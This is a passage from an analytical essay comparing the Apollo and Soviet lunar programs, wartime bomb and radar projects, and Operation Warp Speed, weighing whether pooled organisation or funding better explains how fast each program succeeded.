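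John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, kept pressing for lunar orbit rendezvous, and in November 1961 he bypassed his superiors and wrote to a senior NASA official. Von Braun, whose centre had preferred assembly in Earth orbit, accepted the idea in June 1962. NASA announced its choice on 11 July, and the agency's head stood by it when the president's science adviser objected.

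A persistent engineer outside the chain of command, rather than the central authority, found the best route, while centres with different preferences kept the alternatives under consideration. Having a single agency helped end the argument, because the centres that had lost then worked on the winning plan.

Central authority mattered more in testing. In September 1963 two experienced managers told George Mueller, the new head of crewed spaceflight, that a landing was unlikely before late 1971. The plan was to fly the Saturn V's first stage with dummy stages on top, then add live stages one flight at a time. Mueller instead ordered "all-up" testing, with every stage live and a spacecraft on top from the first launch. Von Braun's engineers thought this reckless, but the first Saturn V flew well in November 1967. The second had serious engine trouble, the third took three astronauts around the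 moon in December 1968, and the sixth carried the crew that made the first landing.

The new test plan and the other changes of those years saved about two years compared with the forecast of a moon landing in late 1971. This estimate is generous, because managers who want more money or a simpler plan have a reason to forecast delay.

Mueller could skip flight tests because NASA had paid for ground tests. In 1962 unstable combustion destroyed an F-1 engine on the test stand, and engineers needed more than two years and some 2,000 full-scale tests to fix the problem. In April 1965, 31 months before the first stage flew, they began firing the whole stage on the ground with all five engines.

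Haste also caused harm. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal, and NASA flew no crews for the next 20 months.

The American space effort was also less united than the usual contrast with the Soviet program suggests. While NASA was building Apollo, the Air Force was developing its own crewed space station, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. The Air Force spent about $1.5 billion on it before the government cancelled it in June 1969, a month before the first moon landing. Apollo didn't suffer noticeably, because the United States could afford both.

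### The Soviet lunar program

The Soviet government approved a very large rocket in June 1960, almost a year before Kennedy's speech. According to Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, the rocket had no clear purpose. Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau (a state organisation resembling an aerospace company) had built the first satellite, wanted to explore space. To win approval, he and his colleagues proposed military uses such as "space battle stations", but the armed forces had not asked for any of them. In September 1960 a general responsible for buying rockets asked what military use a 75-ton spaceship could have.

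By September 1962 the Soviet government had settled on a rocket called the N1 that could put 75 tons into orbit. Korolev did not rank a moon landing first among its uses until July 1963. Soviet officials could dismiss the American schedule as talk until May 1964, when a Saturn I put a mock-up of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit. That July Korolev persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to compete.

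The Soviet government issued its moon-landing decree on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) describes the decree from a draft in a Moscow archive. It set a landing for 1967–68, which allowed three to four years for work that Kennedy had given more than eight. Apollo took 98 months from speech to landing. At that pace, a Soviet program starting in August 1964 would have landed in October 1972, more than three years after the Americans. The late start would therefore have lost the race even if the two programs had been otherwise equal.

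The two countries' moon programs also differed in other ways. The decree gave the landing to Korolev's bureau and a simpler mission, a flight around the moon without landing, to the bureau of his rival Vladimir Chelomei, and each man had his own rocket and spacecraft. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, rival Soviet bureaus built hardware as well as designing it, and the leadership chose between them much later.

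Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, and Korolev then campaigned to take over the flight around the moon. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, a compromise in October 1965 called for a stripped-down version of Korolev's Soyuz spacecraft to fly on Chelomei's Proton rocket. Officials aimed to fly it in late 1967, the 50th anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

The circumlunar part of the divided Soviet program came close to success. In September and November 1968 two uncrewed Soviet craft flew around the moon, but both had serious failures on the way back. Officials cancelled a crewed flight planned for early December, and Apollo 8 orbited the moon at Christmas. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* credits the American win to a last-minute surge of effort, since NASA had added the lunar orbit to Apollo 8's schedule only that August.

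### The quarrel over engines

Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, an efficient combination that had powered his earlier rockets. But liquid oxygen boils away unless kept extremely cold, so a missile that uses it can't stand ready for long. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading rocket engine designer, had turned to propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. They were poisonous and gave less lift, but they suited the missiles that funded his bureau.

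Glushko also had a technical reason. In the early 1950s his large liquid-oxygen engines had repeatedly exploded on the test stand because of unstable combustion. The Americans had the same problem with the F-1 and solved it through testing. Korolev found another designer, Nikolai Kuznetsov, who made aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

Khrushchev ordered a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, to choose between the engines that Korolev and Glushko proposed. It met for two weeks in July 1962, the same month NASA announced its choice of lunar orbit rendezvous. Each side brought its own cost estimates. Korolev estimated the one-time investment at 8.1 million roubles for his engines and 18.9 million for Glushko's. The commission voted unanimously for liquid oxygen, which Korolev favored.

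Glushko then refused to take part. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to make peace, but this failed. Over the next six years Glushko offered his engines for other moon rockets and asked for new reviews of the N1. In 1967 he and Chelomei won approval for a competing moon rocket, the UR-700, when more than 500 organisations were already working on the N1. The government dropped the UR-700 the following year.

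The United States and the Soviet Union each held a proper technical debate and reached a decision in the same month. The Americans who lost the debate joined the winning plan, but the strongest Soviet loser used military money to work against his country's chosen plan. Siddiqi attributes his freedom to do this to the power that designers had gained from their missiles, officials who couldn't judge the technology, and a military that needed Glushko's engines. Designers on both sides cited American programs to support their case, and officials had no good way to check their claims.

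Kuznetsov's engines were efficient but small, with about 150 tons of thrust compared with 690 for the F-1. In 1963 Korolev planned to launch three N1 rockets for each landing and assemble the ship in Earth orbit. In 1964 his engineers switched to lunar orbit rendezvous, two years after NASA chose the same method. They added six engines to the original 24 so that one N1 could lift the whole load.

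| | Saturn V | N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the design | January 1962 | September 1962 |
| First launch | November 1967 | February 1969 |
| Time from approval to first launch | 70 months | 77 months |
| First-stage engines | 5 | 30 |
| Whole first stage fired on the ground before flight | Yes | No |
| Crew | Three, of whom two land | Two, of whom one lands |
| Launches | 13, with one partial failure | 4, all failures |

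The Soviet N1 took only 10% longer than the Saturn V to reach its first launch, but it didn't work. If each engine has a 99% chance of working, all five in the Saturn V's first stage work 95% of the time, and all 30 in the N1's first stage work only 74% of the time. The N1's control system could shut down a few bad engines and carry on, but it needed thorough testing, and the program never built a stand that could fire all 30 together. Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's deputies, resigned in 1964 over the decision not to build one.

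All four N1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished burning. On 3 July 1969, the second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad while Apollo 11 was awaiting liftoff. The official in charge of the cosmonauts wrote in his diary that the explosion had delayed the program by another year or year and a half.

The planned Soviet landing was also more dangerous than Apollo's. Under the flight plan described in *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), one cosmonaut would have climbed outside to get from the main ship to the lander, because a connecting tunnel weighed too much. He would have had about 25 seconds to choose a landing spot.

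### Division or underfunding

Siddiqi, like most historians of the program, blames both the quarrels and the lack of money. His 2004 article gives figures for comparing the two. The 1964 decree budgeted 1.23 billion roubles for the four lunar projects, including 700 million for the landing and 400 million for Chelomei's two projects. Uniting the program by giving all of Chelomei's share to Korolev would have raised the landing budget by more than half, to 1.1 billion roubles. At three dollars to the rouble, the rough rate that Siddiqi uses, this is $3.3 billion, or only about 13% of what Apollo cost.

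The planners had greatly underestimated the cost. By January 1973 the landing program had used 2.4 billion roubles, or about $7.2 billion. The Soviet newspaper article that first revealed the program, in 1989, put its cost at 4.5 billion roubles, or $13.5 billion at the same rate. On these figures the Soviets spent between a quarter and a half as much as the Americans. Currency conversions for the Soviet economy are unreliable, so this is only a rough comparison.

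The timing of Soviet lunar funding did as much harm as the amount. The lunar budget rose until 1963 or 1964 and then stayed almost flat until about 1970, according to an interview that FAS published. The Americans were building test stands in those years. The Soviet military ran the space budget and was trying to match the American missile force. Two successive defence ministers opposed flights to the moon, and one of them, Andrei Grechko, told an official who asked for help that he would give neither people nor money.

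In his book, published by NASA, Siddiqi attributes the rocket's failures in flight to the military withholding funds, which led the engineers to leave out crucial ground tests. Smithsonian magazine blames a lack of time as well as money, and considers the chaotic management a bigger problem than the late start.

The quarrel with Glushko also did damage. His missile engines took up most of the country's best test site, so Kuznetsov struggled to test his own. No authority made the moon landing its priority. Siddiqi also reports that Mikhail Yangel's bureau, which had agreed to build several stages of the lunar craft, pulled out in January 1965 because it had too much other work, and later agreed to build only the lander's engine.

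But Kuznetsov's engine was fairly good. His staff kept improving it after the government suspended the N1 in 1974, and managers kept 150 of the engines in storage. An American company bought three dozen in the 1990s, and two of them launched an Antares rocket in 2013. Another engine from the same stock failed in 2014 and destroyed an Antares. The design seems to have needed more time and testing, which money could have bought without Glushko's help.

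The Soviet rocket engineers' record also supports this, but not conclusively. In the 1950s the same engineers built the R-7, the missile that launched the first satellite. Siddiqi credits its success to strong state funding and to a council in which the chief designers settled their differences. By the mid-1960s they had lost both advantages, so we can't tell from comparing the two periods which mattered more.

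D'Souza and colleagues say that successful crash programs shared a clear goal with a deadline, a large budget, an integrated command and a committed sponsor in government. The Soviet lunar program had none of these until 1964, and afterwards it had only the goal and the deadline. A unified program that started in 1964 with the same money would probably have failed too, or landed long after 1969. A well-funded but divided program might well have landed, since the Soviet missile industry was also well funded and divided, and it succeeded. In the late 1960s Chelomei and Yangel fought so hard over the next generation of missiles that the leadership funded both men's designs, which wasted billions of roubles but produced the missiles.

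Historians have also changed their minds about which country was the centralized one. Before the Soviet archives opened, Western scholars such as Loren Graham described Soviet science as highly centralized, so someone comparing the two countries in 1980 could have used the moon race to argue that central control slows research. Scholars have since learned more about the Soviet side, and the same race now supports the opposite conclusion.

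### Germany's uranium groups

The German Army took over uranium research in September 1939, more than two years before the Americans began their full-scale effort. The Army wanted to bring the physicists together at an institute in Berlin, but most of them preferred to stay at their universities, so the work spread over about nine institutes. Werner Heisenberg led the theoretical work from Leipzig and Berlin, Paul Harteck worked in Hamburg, and Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist, ran his own reactor group. The Post Ministry paid for another laboratory.

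These groups competed for the same scarce materials from the start. In 1940 Harteck arranged to borrow a large block of dry ice for a reactor experiment and asked for as much uranium as he could get, but Heisenberg wanted uranium too. Harteck received about 185 kilograms, too little for the experiment to show anything, and his dry ice evaporated.

The Germans also needed heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many. They had rejected graphite, which the Americans used for the same purpose, after measuring an impure sample in 1941. Nearly all their heavy water came from one plant in Norway, which Norwegian saboteurs and American bombers put out of action in 1943.

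At the end of the war, Heisenberg's last reactor, in a cellar in Haigerloch, held 664 cubes of uranium metal. Physicists later estimated that it needed about 50% more uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Diebner's group had about 400 more cubes elsewhere, which would have brought the total to about 1,060, slightly more than the reactor needed. This is the clearest example in any of these programs of groups that would have had enough material if they had pooled it.

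Pooling the uranium cubes would still not have given Germany a bomb. A working reactor in early 1945 would have come more than two years after the one in Chicago, and the Americans needed 31 months and enormous factories to get from that reactor to their first test. Germany had no such factories because its leaders decided in 1942 not to build them.

Early in 1942 the German Army's weapons office concluded that uranium would not affect the outcome of the war, and it handed most of the work to a civilian research council. On 4 June Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, on the research. Speer recalled after the war that they had asked for surprisingly little money and had told him not to expect a bomb for several years. Thirteen days after the briefing, Roosevelt approved the plan to bring the US Army into the American bomb program.

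Germany's total spending on uranium was about a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost, so rivalry between the German research groups can explain only a small part of Germany's failure to build a bomb. The Nazi government had also driven out many of its best physicists, and several refugees from Europe, including Szilard and Wigner, helped start the American project. Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg had worked out how little uranium-235 a bomb needs, the finding that changed American minds in 1941.

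The German decision may have been sensible, since a country at war on several fronts, under air attack and short of electricity, could hardly have finished plants like those at Oak Ridge. If so, the decision reflected Germany's limited resources, and a single German uranium office would probably have made the same choice.

### Two small projects in Japan

Japan split its work between its Army and Navy, which were bitter rivals. The Army paid Yoshio Nishina, a physicist at the Riken institute in Tokyo, who tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, the method that Philip Abelson was using for the US Navy. The Japanese Navy later paid Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto, who planned to use a centrifuge.

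In 1943 a group of physicists advising the Japanese Navy reported that a bomb was possible in principle, but they thought Japan couldn't build one in time for the war and the United States probably couldn't either. Nishina's apparatus never enriched uranium to a useful degree, and an air raid in April 1945 destroyed the building that housed it. The Kyoto centrifuge never got beyond the design stage.

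Neither the Japanese army's bomb project nor the navy's had enough uranium ore, and merging them would not have fixed the shortage. The two services had chosen different methods, which is the parallel approach that economists recommend, but it was worthless at this scale because neither team had the resources to test its method properly. The Japanese case therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence on pooling, though writers sometimes list it as an example of the harm rivalry does.

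### Radar in Germany and Japan

Radar is a better test than the bomb because every major power could afford it. Germany began the war with excellent sets. GEMA, a small company that worked closely with the Navy, made the Freya, which gave early warning of aircraft. The electronics firm Telefunken made the Würzburg, which aimed guns. Germany had this early success even though the Navy and the air force ordered separately and firms guarded their designs.

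Germany fell behind in radar when the Allies moved to microwaves, because it had no powerful microwave generator. In February 1943 a British bomber crashed near Rotterdam with a cavity magnetron on board. German officials formed a working group of firms and armed services to copy the device. The first airborne sets from this work reached a few night fighters in the last weeks of the war, about 26 months after the crash.

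The Americans, who also started with a working magnetron, took between 15 and 38 months to bring their first microwave gun-aiming sets into use. The German delay falls within that range, despite bombing and shortages. Both countries needed a year or more to turn a known device into equipment soldiers could use. Most of Germany's lag in microwaves came from learning about the magnetron 28 months after the Americans.

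A Japanese Navy laboratory and the Japan Radio Company developed a 10-centimetre cavity magnetron by about 1939, before Randall and Boot did in Britain. The Navy had a microwave radar set on a battleship in 1942. But the Navy shared little with the Army, and Japan's electronics industry was too small to make reliable sets in large numbers.

Even basic knowledge spread poorly within Japan. When Japanese troops captured Singapore in 1942, they found British radar notes that repeatedly mentioned a "Yagi" antenna. A British prisoner had to tell Japanese experts that the antenna was named after the Japanese professor who had helped invent it.

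In Japan, the discovery came early and the useful equipment came late, which fits the earlier finding that large resources matter most at the production stage. Secrecy between the military services surely caused delays, but nobody can say how long they were, because Japanese factories couldn't have matched American output even with perfect cooperation.

### The Soviet bomb: building with the answer in hand

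The Soviet atomic bomb is the best of these cases for distinguishing the effect of pooling from the effect of wealth. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States and had just lost about 27 million people, but it ran a single project. It also had a great deal of information about the American bomb.

The physicist Igor Kurchatov had led a small Soviet laboratory since 1943. Stalin began the full effort to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, by putting it under a committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, his former secret police chief. Siddiqi writes that the project had almost limitless state resources and no competition until the late 1950s, and stresses that it was an exception in Soviet science. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

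Klaus Fuchs and other spies had sent detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet leaders chose to copy it instead of their own scientists' design. Smyth's official American history also came out in Russian. If this information saved most of the work, the Soviet project should have been much faster than the American one.

| Interval | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
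| Full-scale project begins to first test | 37 months (June 1942 – July 1945) | 48 months (August 1945 – August 1949) |
| First experimental reactor to first test | 31 months | 32 months |
| First production reactor to first test | 10 months | 14 months |

The Soviet project was slower by the first measure and about the same by the second. The Soviet Union was short of uranium ore, since the Americans and British had secured the richest known supply, in the Congo. Its scientists also had to repeat many measurements, partly because the stolen figures might have been false. It also had to build factories, reactors and chemical plants, which takes time even with a drawing of the bomb.

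Espionage shortened the Soviet bomb project, by one to three years according to most historians' estimates. The timing of the second Soviet bomb gives some support for this range. Soviet scientists tested this lighter, more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, 25 months after their copy of the American bomb. Part of that gap exists only because they had given the copy priority, so espionage may have saved less than 25 months.

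The most valuable information for the Soviet bomb program was public. The destruction of Hiroshima showed Moscow that a bomb was possible, and Stalin was willing to pay for one. Results from a separate organisation had also persuaded the Americans to spend money in 1941, when they received the MAUD report, and did the same for Khrushchev in 1964, after Apollo's early flights.

Britain had the knowledge to build a bomb but lacked the resources to build one quickly. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who led the team that designed the British bomb. The government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. This small national project took 69 months, 21 months longer than the Soviet one, despite what its scientists had learned inside the American program. Pooling and knowledge were enough to produce a bomb, but the speed seems to have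 depended on money and industrial priority.

### How much the comparisons can support

Well-funded missile programs succeeded even when they were divided. In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force built rival medium-range missiles, the Jupiter and the Thor, and both entered service. The Soviet Union's rival missiles of the late 1960s also entered service. Division cost both governments a lot of money, but each got the missiles it wanted. This counts against pooling as the main cause of speed, because if it were, well-funded divided programs should fail or finish late.

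The Soviet moon landing program and the German and Japanese bomb programs were poorly funded and divided, and all three failed. Britain's, the only poorly funded program here that was united, succeeded slowly. Across these cases, funding predicts the outcome better than organisation does. They can't settle the question, though, because there are only a handful of them, historians chose them because they were famous, and "well funded" is partly a judgement made after the event.

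The countries' programs were also not independent of each other. The Americans received the magnetron from Britain, the Soviets copied the American plutonium bomb, and Kennedy announced the goal of a moon landing six weeks after the first Soviet crewed spaceflight. Differences in their results therefore reflect more than how each country organised its research.

The table sets out the cases with the differences that make them hard to compare.

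| Program | How far pooled | Resources | Outcome | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Far: one agency and one command, with work spread among contractors | About $25 billion | Landing in July 1969 | Started three years earlier than its rival; larger economy |
| Soviet lunar landing | Little: rival bureaus, and the main engine designer refused to help | Perhaps $7–14 billion | Four failed launches, 1969–72 | Late start; hostile military; no full ground test of the first stage |
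| German uranium work | Little: about nine institutes competing for material | About a thousandth of the Manhattan Project | No working reactor | Decision of 1942 not to build factories; exiled scientists; bombing |
| Japanese uranium work | Little: separate Army and Navy projects | Very small | Almost no enriched uranium | Hardly any uranium ore; air raids |
| Soviet bomb | Far: one committee and no rivals | Nearly unlimited for a poor country | Test in August 1949 | Espionage; proof that a bomb was possible; war damage |
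| British bomb | Far: one small national project | Modest | Test in October 1952 | Experience at Los Alamos; weak postwar economy |
| German radar | Partly: separate orders by the services, joint work on microwaves from 1943 | Large | Strong early sets, microwaves too late | No magnetron until a captured one in 1943; bombing |
| Japanese radar | Little: the Army and Navy shared almost nothing | Small electronics industry | Early magnetron, few good sets | Shortage of materials and skilled workers |

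## Estimates of time saved: Operation Warp Speed

The race for a COVID-19 vaccine is easier to analyse than the races for the bomb and the moon because companies in several countries began work within weeks of each other, and the American government gave them very different amounts of help. Pfizer, whose vaccine reached Americans first, refused development money from Operation Warp Speed but sold it doses in advance. We can therefore compare Pfizer with a company that took development money, in the same year and under the same regulator.

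### What the government pooled and what it left alone

The Departments of Defense and of Health and Human Services announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The first of its 300 million doses were due by January 2021. Officials cut a list of about 100 candidate vaccines to 14 and then to eight, according to Michigan Public (2021), and eventually backed six.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the program's selection rules in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). A vaccine candidate needed good early data and a production method that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. It also had to be able to start phase 3, the large final trial, between July and November 2020. Only companies that were already well advanced in May could meet these conditions. Because the program chose candidates that were already likely to succeed,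 it is harder to tell how much it sped them up.

The six candidates used three technologies, with two companies on each:

- **Messenger RNA (Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech).** The vaccine carries instructions that make the body's cells produce the coronavirus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognise it.
- **Viral vector (Janssen and AstraZeneca).** A harmless altered virus delivers similar instructions.
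- **Protein (Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK).** The vaccine contains purified spike protein and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

Developers can make all three kinds without growing the coronavirus itself, which saved time. No company had ever licensed a messenger RNA vaccine.

The program paid for production before the trials had finished, so five of the six companies were making vaccine on a commercial scale by January 2021, when regulators had authorised only two products. It ordered an initial 100 million doses from each company. It also prepared trial sites and worked with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises vaccines, to agree on what results would count as success. D’Souza and colleagues report that the FDA once turned a letter into formal guidance in two weeks, a process that normally takes a year. By December 2020 officials had put priority ratings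 on 18 supply contracts. Fortune (2020) reports that most companies were to send their doses through one distributor, McKesson, while Pfizer shipped its own.

The companies kept their research to themselves. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), officials told auditors that the government had no rights to most of the inventions behind the vaccines. It could generally obtain data on the production process, but not the vaccine formulas or the know-how to make them. Defense officials negotiated a clause that let another manufacturer take over a vaccine if its owner abandoned it, and every company but Pfizer accepted it. Warp Speed is poor evidence for merging research teams, because it pooled money, trial standards and logistics while the companies developed competing vaccines separately.

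Estimates of Operation Warp Speed's cost vary partly because people counted at different times. GAO found that the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the vaccine purchase orders at $29.2 billion, close to the $26–30 billion that some officials give for the whole program. The government raised its orders from 600 million doses in November 2020 to 1.2 billion by April 2021. Those later orders can't have made development faster, so the $13 billion is probably a better guide to what the speed cost.

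### Paying for the work and paying for success

Push funding pays a company's costs whether or not its product works, while pull funding pays only for a successful product, through a prize or a promise to buy. Warp Speed gave pull funding to all six companies and push funding to all but Pfizer.

D'Souza and colleagues use an example to show why a government might want to pay companies' costs directly as well as reward success. Two companies each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine and build capacity. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 10% chance. If the government pays only for success, the first needs a $2 billion reward to break even and the second needs $10 billion. A government that offers everyone the same reward must offer $10 billion to attract both, and should expect to pay (0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion, or $6 billion. Paying both companies' costs directly would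 cost $2 billion.

The extra $4 billion comes from offering every company the same reward. Separate rewards of $2 billion and $10 billion would also cost $2 billion on average, but the government would have to know each company's odds of success, which companies have a reason to understate. With push funding, the government needs to know only their costs.

Push funding also lets the funder order and pay for early construction, while a company that relies on sales can save money by building a small plant and delivering slowly. But companies may overstate their costs, or take grants for projects they don't seriously expect to finish. The economists Amrita Ahuja, Susan Athey and their co-authors, whose work D'Souza and colleagues draw on, recommended covering about 85% of costs through push funding and making the rest conditional on success.

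The contracts with the two leading companies show the difference in practice.

| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| US development money | None | $430 million in April 2020, later raised to almost $1 billion |
| First purchase contract | July 2020: 100 million doses for $1.95 billion | August 2020: 100 million doses for $1.2 billion, plus $300 million if authorised by 31 January 2021 |
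| When the government paid | On delivery, after authorisation | In stages, before authorisation |
| Who made the vaccine | Pfizer | Contract manufacturers |
| US officials in the plants | No | Yes |
| Start of phase 3 | 27 July 2020 | 27 July 2020 |
| US authorisation | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |

The government thus committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's development and first 100 million doses, and $1.95 billion to Pfizer's first 100 million doses. It also carried most of Moderna's risk, but owed Pfizer nothing if its vaccine failed. Pfizer still finished a week earlier, which means that a rich company could run at full speed without push funding. The comparison doesn't show that push funding was useless, because Pfizer was one of the world's largest drug companies and Moderna had never brought a product to market.

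### Which vaccines to back, and how many

Ahuja, Athey and their co-authors estimated the odds of success and the risk of joint failure for 20 vaccine candidates that were leading when Warp Speed was making its choices. In their model, a candidate can fail because no vaccine works against the virus, because its whole technology or a smaller family within it fails, or because of a problem with the product itself.

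D'Souza and colleagues use the model to choose four candidates. The four with the best individual odds each have a 28.8% chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74.3%. But three of the four are inactivated vaccines, made from killed coronavirus, and if that method doesn't work against the virus, all three fail. Allowing for this lowers the chance to 63.1%.

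Replacing one of the inactivated vaccines with a messenger RNA candidate raises the chance of at least one success to 65.8%. The messenger RNA candidate has only a 21.6% chance of success, but it can still work if the inactivated vaccines fail.

The table shows how the chance grows as the planner adds the most useful remaining candidate each time.

| Number backed | Technology of the last one added | Its own chance | Chance that at least one works |
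|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inactivated virus | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 2 | Viral vector | 28.8% | 48.4% |
| 3 | Messenger RNA | 21.6% | 58.4% |
| 4 | Inactivated virus | 28.8% | 65.8% |
| 6 | Protein | 18.4% | 74.5% |
| 10 | Viral vector | 18.4% | 82.1% |
| 15 | DNA | 9.2% | 85.8% |
| 20 | Protein | 13.2% | 87.3% |

Going from six candidates to 20 raises the chance of a working vaccine by 12.8 percentage points, but the twentieth adds only 0.2. Athey and others nevertheless urged the government in 2020 to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. At 20 candidates, each would cost $3.5 billion, so the twentieth is worth funding only if a working vaccine is worth at least $1.75 trillion. Forecasters put the pandemic's total harm to the United States at $16 trillion, so a vaccine that prevented a ninth of that harm would justify funding the twentieth candidate.

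The model's odds for the two best candidates on each of Warp Speed's three technologies give an expected total of about 1.3 successes, but four of the program's six vaccines eventually won American authorisation. The program may have been lucky, or the coronavirus may have been an easier target than past failures had suggested.

The model estimates whether a vaccine will work. To estimate how many months a program saves, we also need to know which candidates companies would have dropped or delayed without public money. D'Souza and colleagues apply the crowding argument here, and suspect that companies left to themselves would have neglected messenger RNA. But Moderna and BioNTech specialised in messenger RNA and had chosen it before Warp Speed existed. Earlier public money had helped, including up to $24.6 million that a Defense Department research agency awarded Moderna in 2013 to develop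 the technology. That award was less than 0.2% of what the government committed to Warp Speed by the end of 2020.

### When the first vaccine would have come anyway

Much of the fastest work came before Operation Warp Speed. Chinese authorities published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Two days later, on 13 January, scientists at Moderna and the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, settled the design of their vaccine, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech agreed to work together that month, and BioNTech began human trials in Germany in April.

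When Warp Speed was announced, 123 of the 340 days between Moderna's vaccine design and its American authorisation had already passed. The health department had already made awards to Moderna, Janssen and Sanofi. GAO counts these awards as part of Warp Speed, but ordinary emergency grants were enough to get the companies started, without a new command or a portfolio of vaccines.

Pfizer's record is the best evidence on what would have happened without development funding. Michigan Public reported that Moncef Slaoui, the program's scientific head, said of the company, "They want to take all the financial risk," though it also wanted assurance of a market. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he had turned the money down to keep his scientists free of bureaucracy. The company had completed a production run within about 100 days of its agreement with BioNTech. It signed its American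 purchase contract on 22 July, five days before phase 3 began, so it had prepared the trial without that contract.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that vaccines could have arrived about as early without Warp Speed. Britain began giving the Pfizer vaccine on 8 December 2020, six days before the United States did. It had ordered 30 million doses two days before the United States signed its own order. Russia began mass vaccination with its own vaccine on 5 December, having registered it in August before any large trial. China had given its vaccines to selected groups since July, and approved one for general use at the end of December. On 30 December Britain authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine, which Oxford University had designed. AstraZeneca had received Warp Speed money, but Britain based its decision on trials that Oxford had run in Britain and Brazil.

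These countries don't show what would have happened without government help, because Germany gave BioNTech a grant of up to €375 million and the Russian and Chinese states backed their own developers. The vaccines also differed in quality, and several became available on weaker evidence than the FDA would have accepted. But several national efforts with little common direction produced usable vaccines within about a month of each other.

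The table compares the first American vaccinations, in December 2020, with the dates that other baselines imply. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, made his 12-to-18-month forecast in February 2020, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*.

| Baseline | First vaccine without the program | Time saved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
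| A typical vaccine, ten years | About 2030 | 9 years | Describes ordinary times, with no urgency |
| The fastest earlier new vaccine, for mumps, four years | About 2024 | 3 years | Dates from the 1960s, before modern methods |
| Fauci's forecast | February–August 2021 | 2–8 months | Predates all the trial results |
| Pfizer, with no development money | December 2020 | None | Pfizer still had an American purchase contract |
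| Foreign vaccines | December 2020 | None | Other governments also paid |

Even the gain over Fauci's forecast, which many people thought was too optimistic, isn't all due to the program. Both messenger RNA vaccines proved about 95% effective, which made the trial results clear sooner. Infections also surged in the autumn, so volunteers caught the virus faster and the trials finished earlier than they would have in a quieter season.

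Money could not shorten the rest of the wait. The FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half the volunteers, and Pfizer gave that dose three weeks after the first. Even if everyone had joined on 27 July, Pfizer could not have had the data before mid-October. It applied in late November, so recruiting volunteers and preparing the application added only about five weeks.

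The program probably saved between nothing and a month or two on the first authorisation. The upper figure allows for the possibility that Pfizer would have spent more cautiously over the summer without a large American order. The estimate is rough, but a saving of nine years is not plausible.

### Earlier doses

The program fell far short of its production target of 300 million doses by January. Its contracts had always called for fewer doses by then. Michigan Public reports that Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver only 55 million by the end of 2020. By 31 January 2021 they had released 63.7 million, only 32% of the 200 million due by the end of March. Deliveries reached 300 million around the end of April, three months late.

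Companies told GAO that they waited four to twelve weeks for materials that had taken a week before the pandemic. The program asked for 16 military personnel to fill quality-control jobs at two short-staffed plants. Warp Speed could give its companies priority for scarce goods, but they all needed the same goods at once.

The program still brought a large number of doses forward. The clearest way to see this is to ask what Pfizer could have supplied alone. By GAO's figures, the government expected these deliveries by the end of May 2021:

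- Pfizer: 200 million doses, enough for 100 million people
- Moderna: 200 million doses, enough for 100 million people
- Janssen: 87 million doses of a one-dose vaccine, enough for 87 million people

Together the three companies covered 287 million people, more than the country's 265 million adults. Pfizer alone would have covered 38% of adults. It expected to deliver another 100 million doses by the end of July, or 50 million a month. At that rate it would have supplied two doses for every adult by about mid-December 2021, six and a half months later than the three companies together.

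This is close to an upper limit on the gain, because without Warp Speed, Moderna and Janssen would still have produced something, later or in smaller amounts, and Pfizer might have expanded faster if it had been the only supplier. However, Pfizer's output also benefited from the government's power to give Pfizer's suppliers priority. According to Fortune (2020), Slaoui said in December 2020 that Pfizer hadn't wanted government resources, and that support under the Defense Production Act would have given officials legal power to intervene in its manufacturing. But by spring 2021 all six vaccines had priority ratings.

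A comparison with Europe gives a smaller gain. By 27 March 2021 Americans had received about 45 doses per 100 people, and the European Union reached that level seven weeks later, around mid-May. The EU had also pooled its purchasing by negotiating jointly for its 27 members, but it had spent less at risk and signed its contract with Pfizer in November 2020, almost four months after the United States.

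The United States gained some of those seven weeks by leaving other countries with fewer doses. The EU exported about 77 million doses between December and late March, while the United States kept nearly all of its own. The program's worldwide gain in doses came from the extra factory capacity it paid for and was smaller than the American lead suggests.

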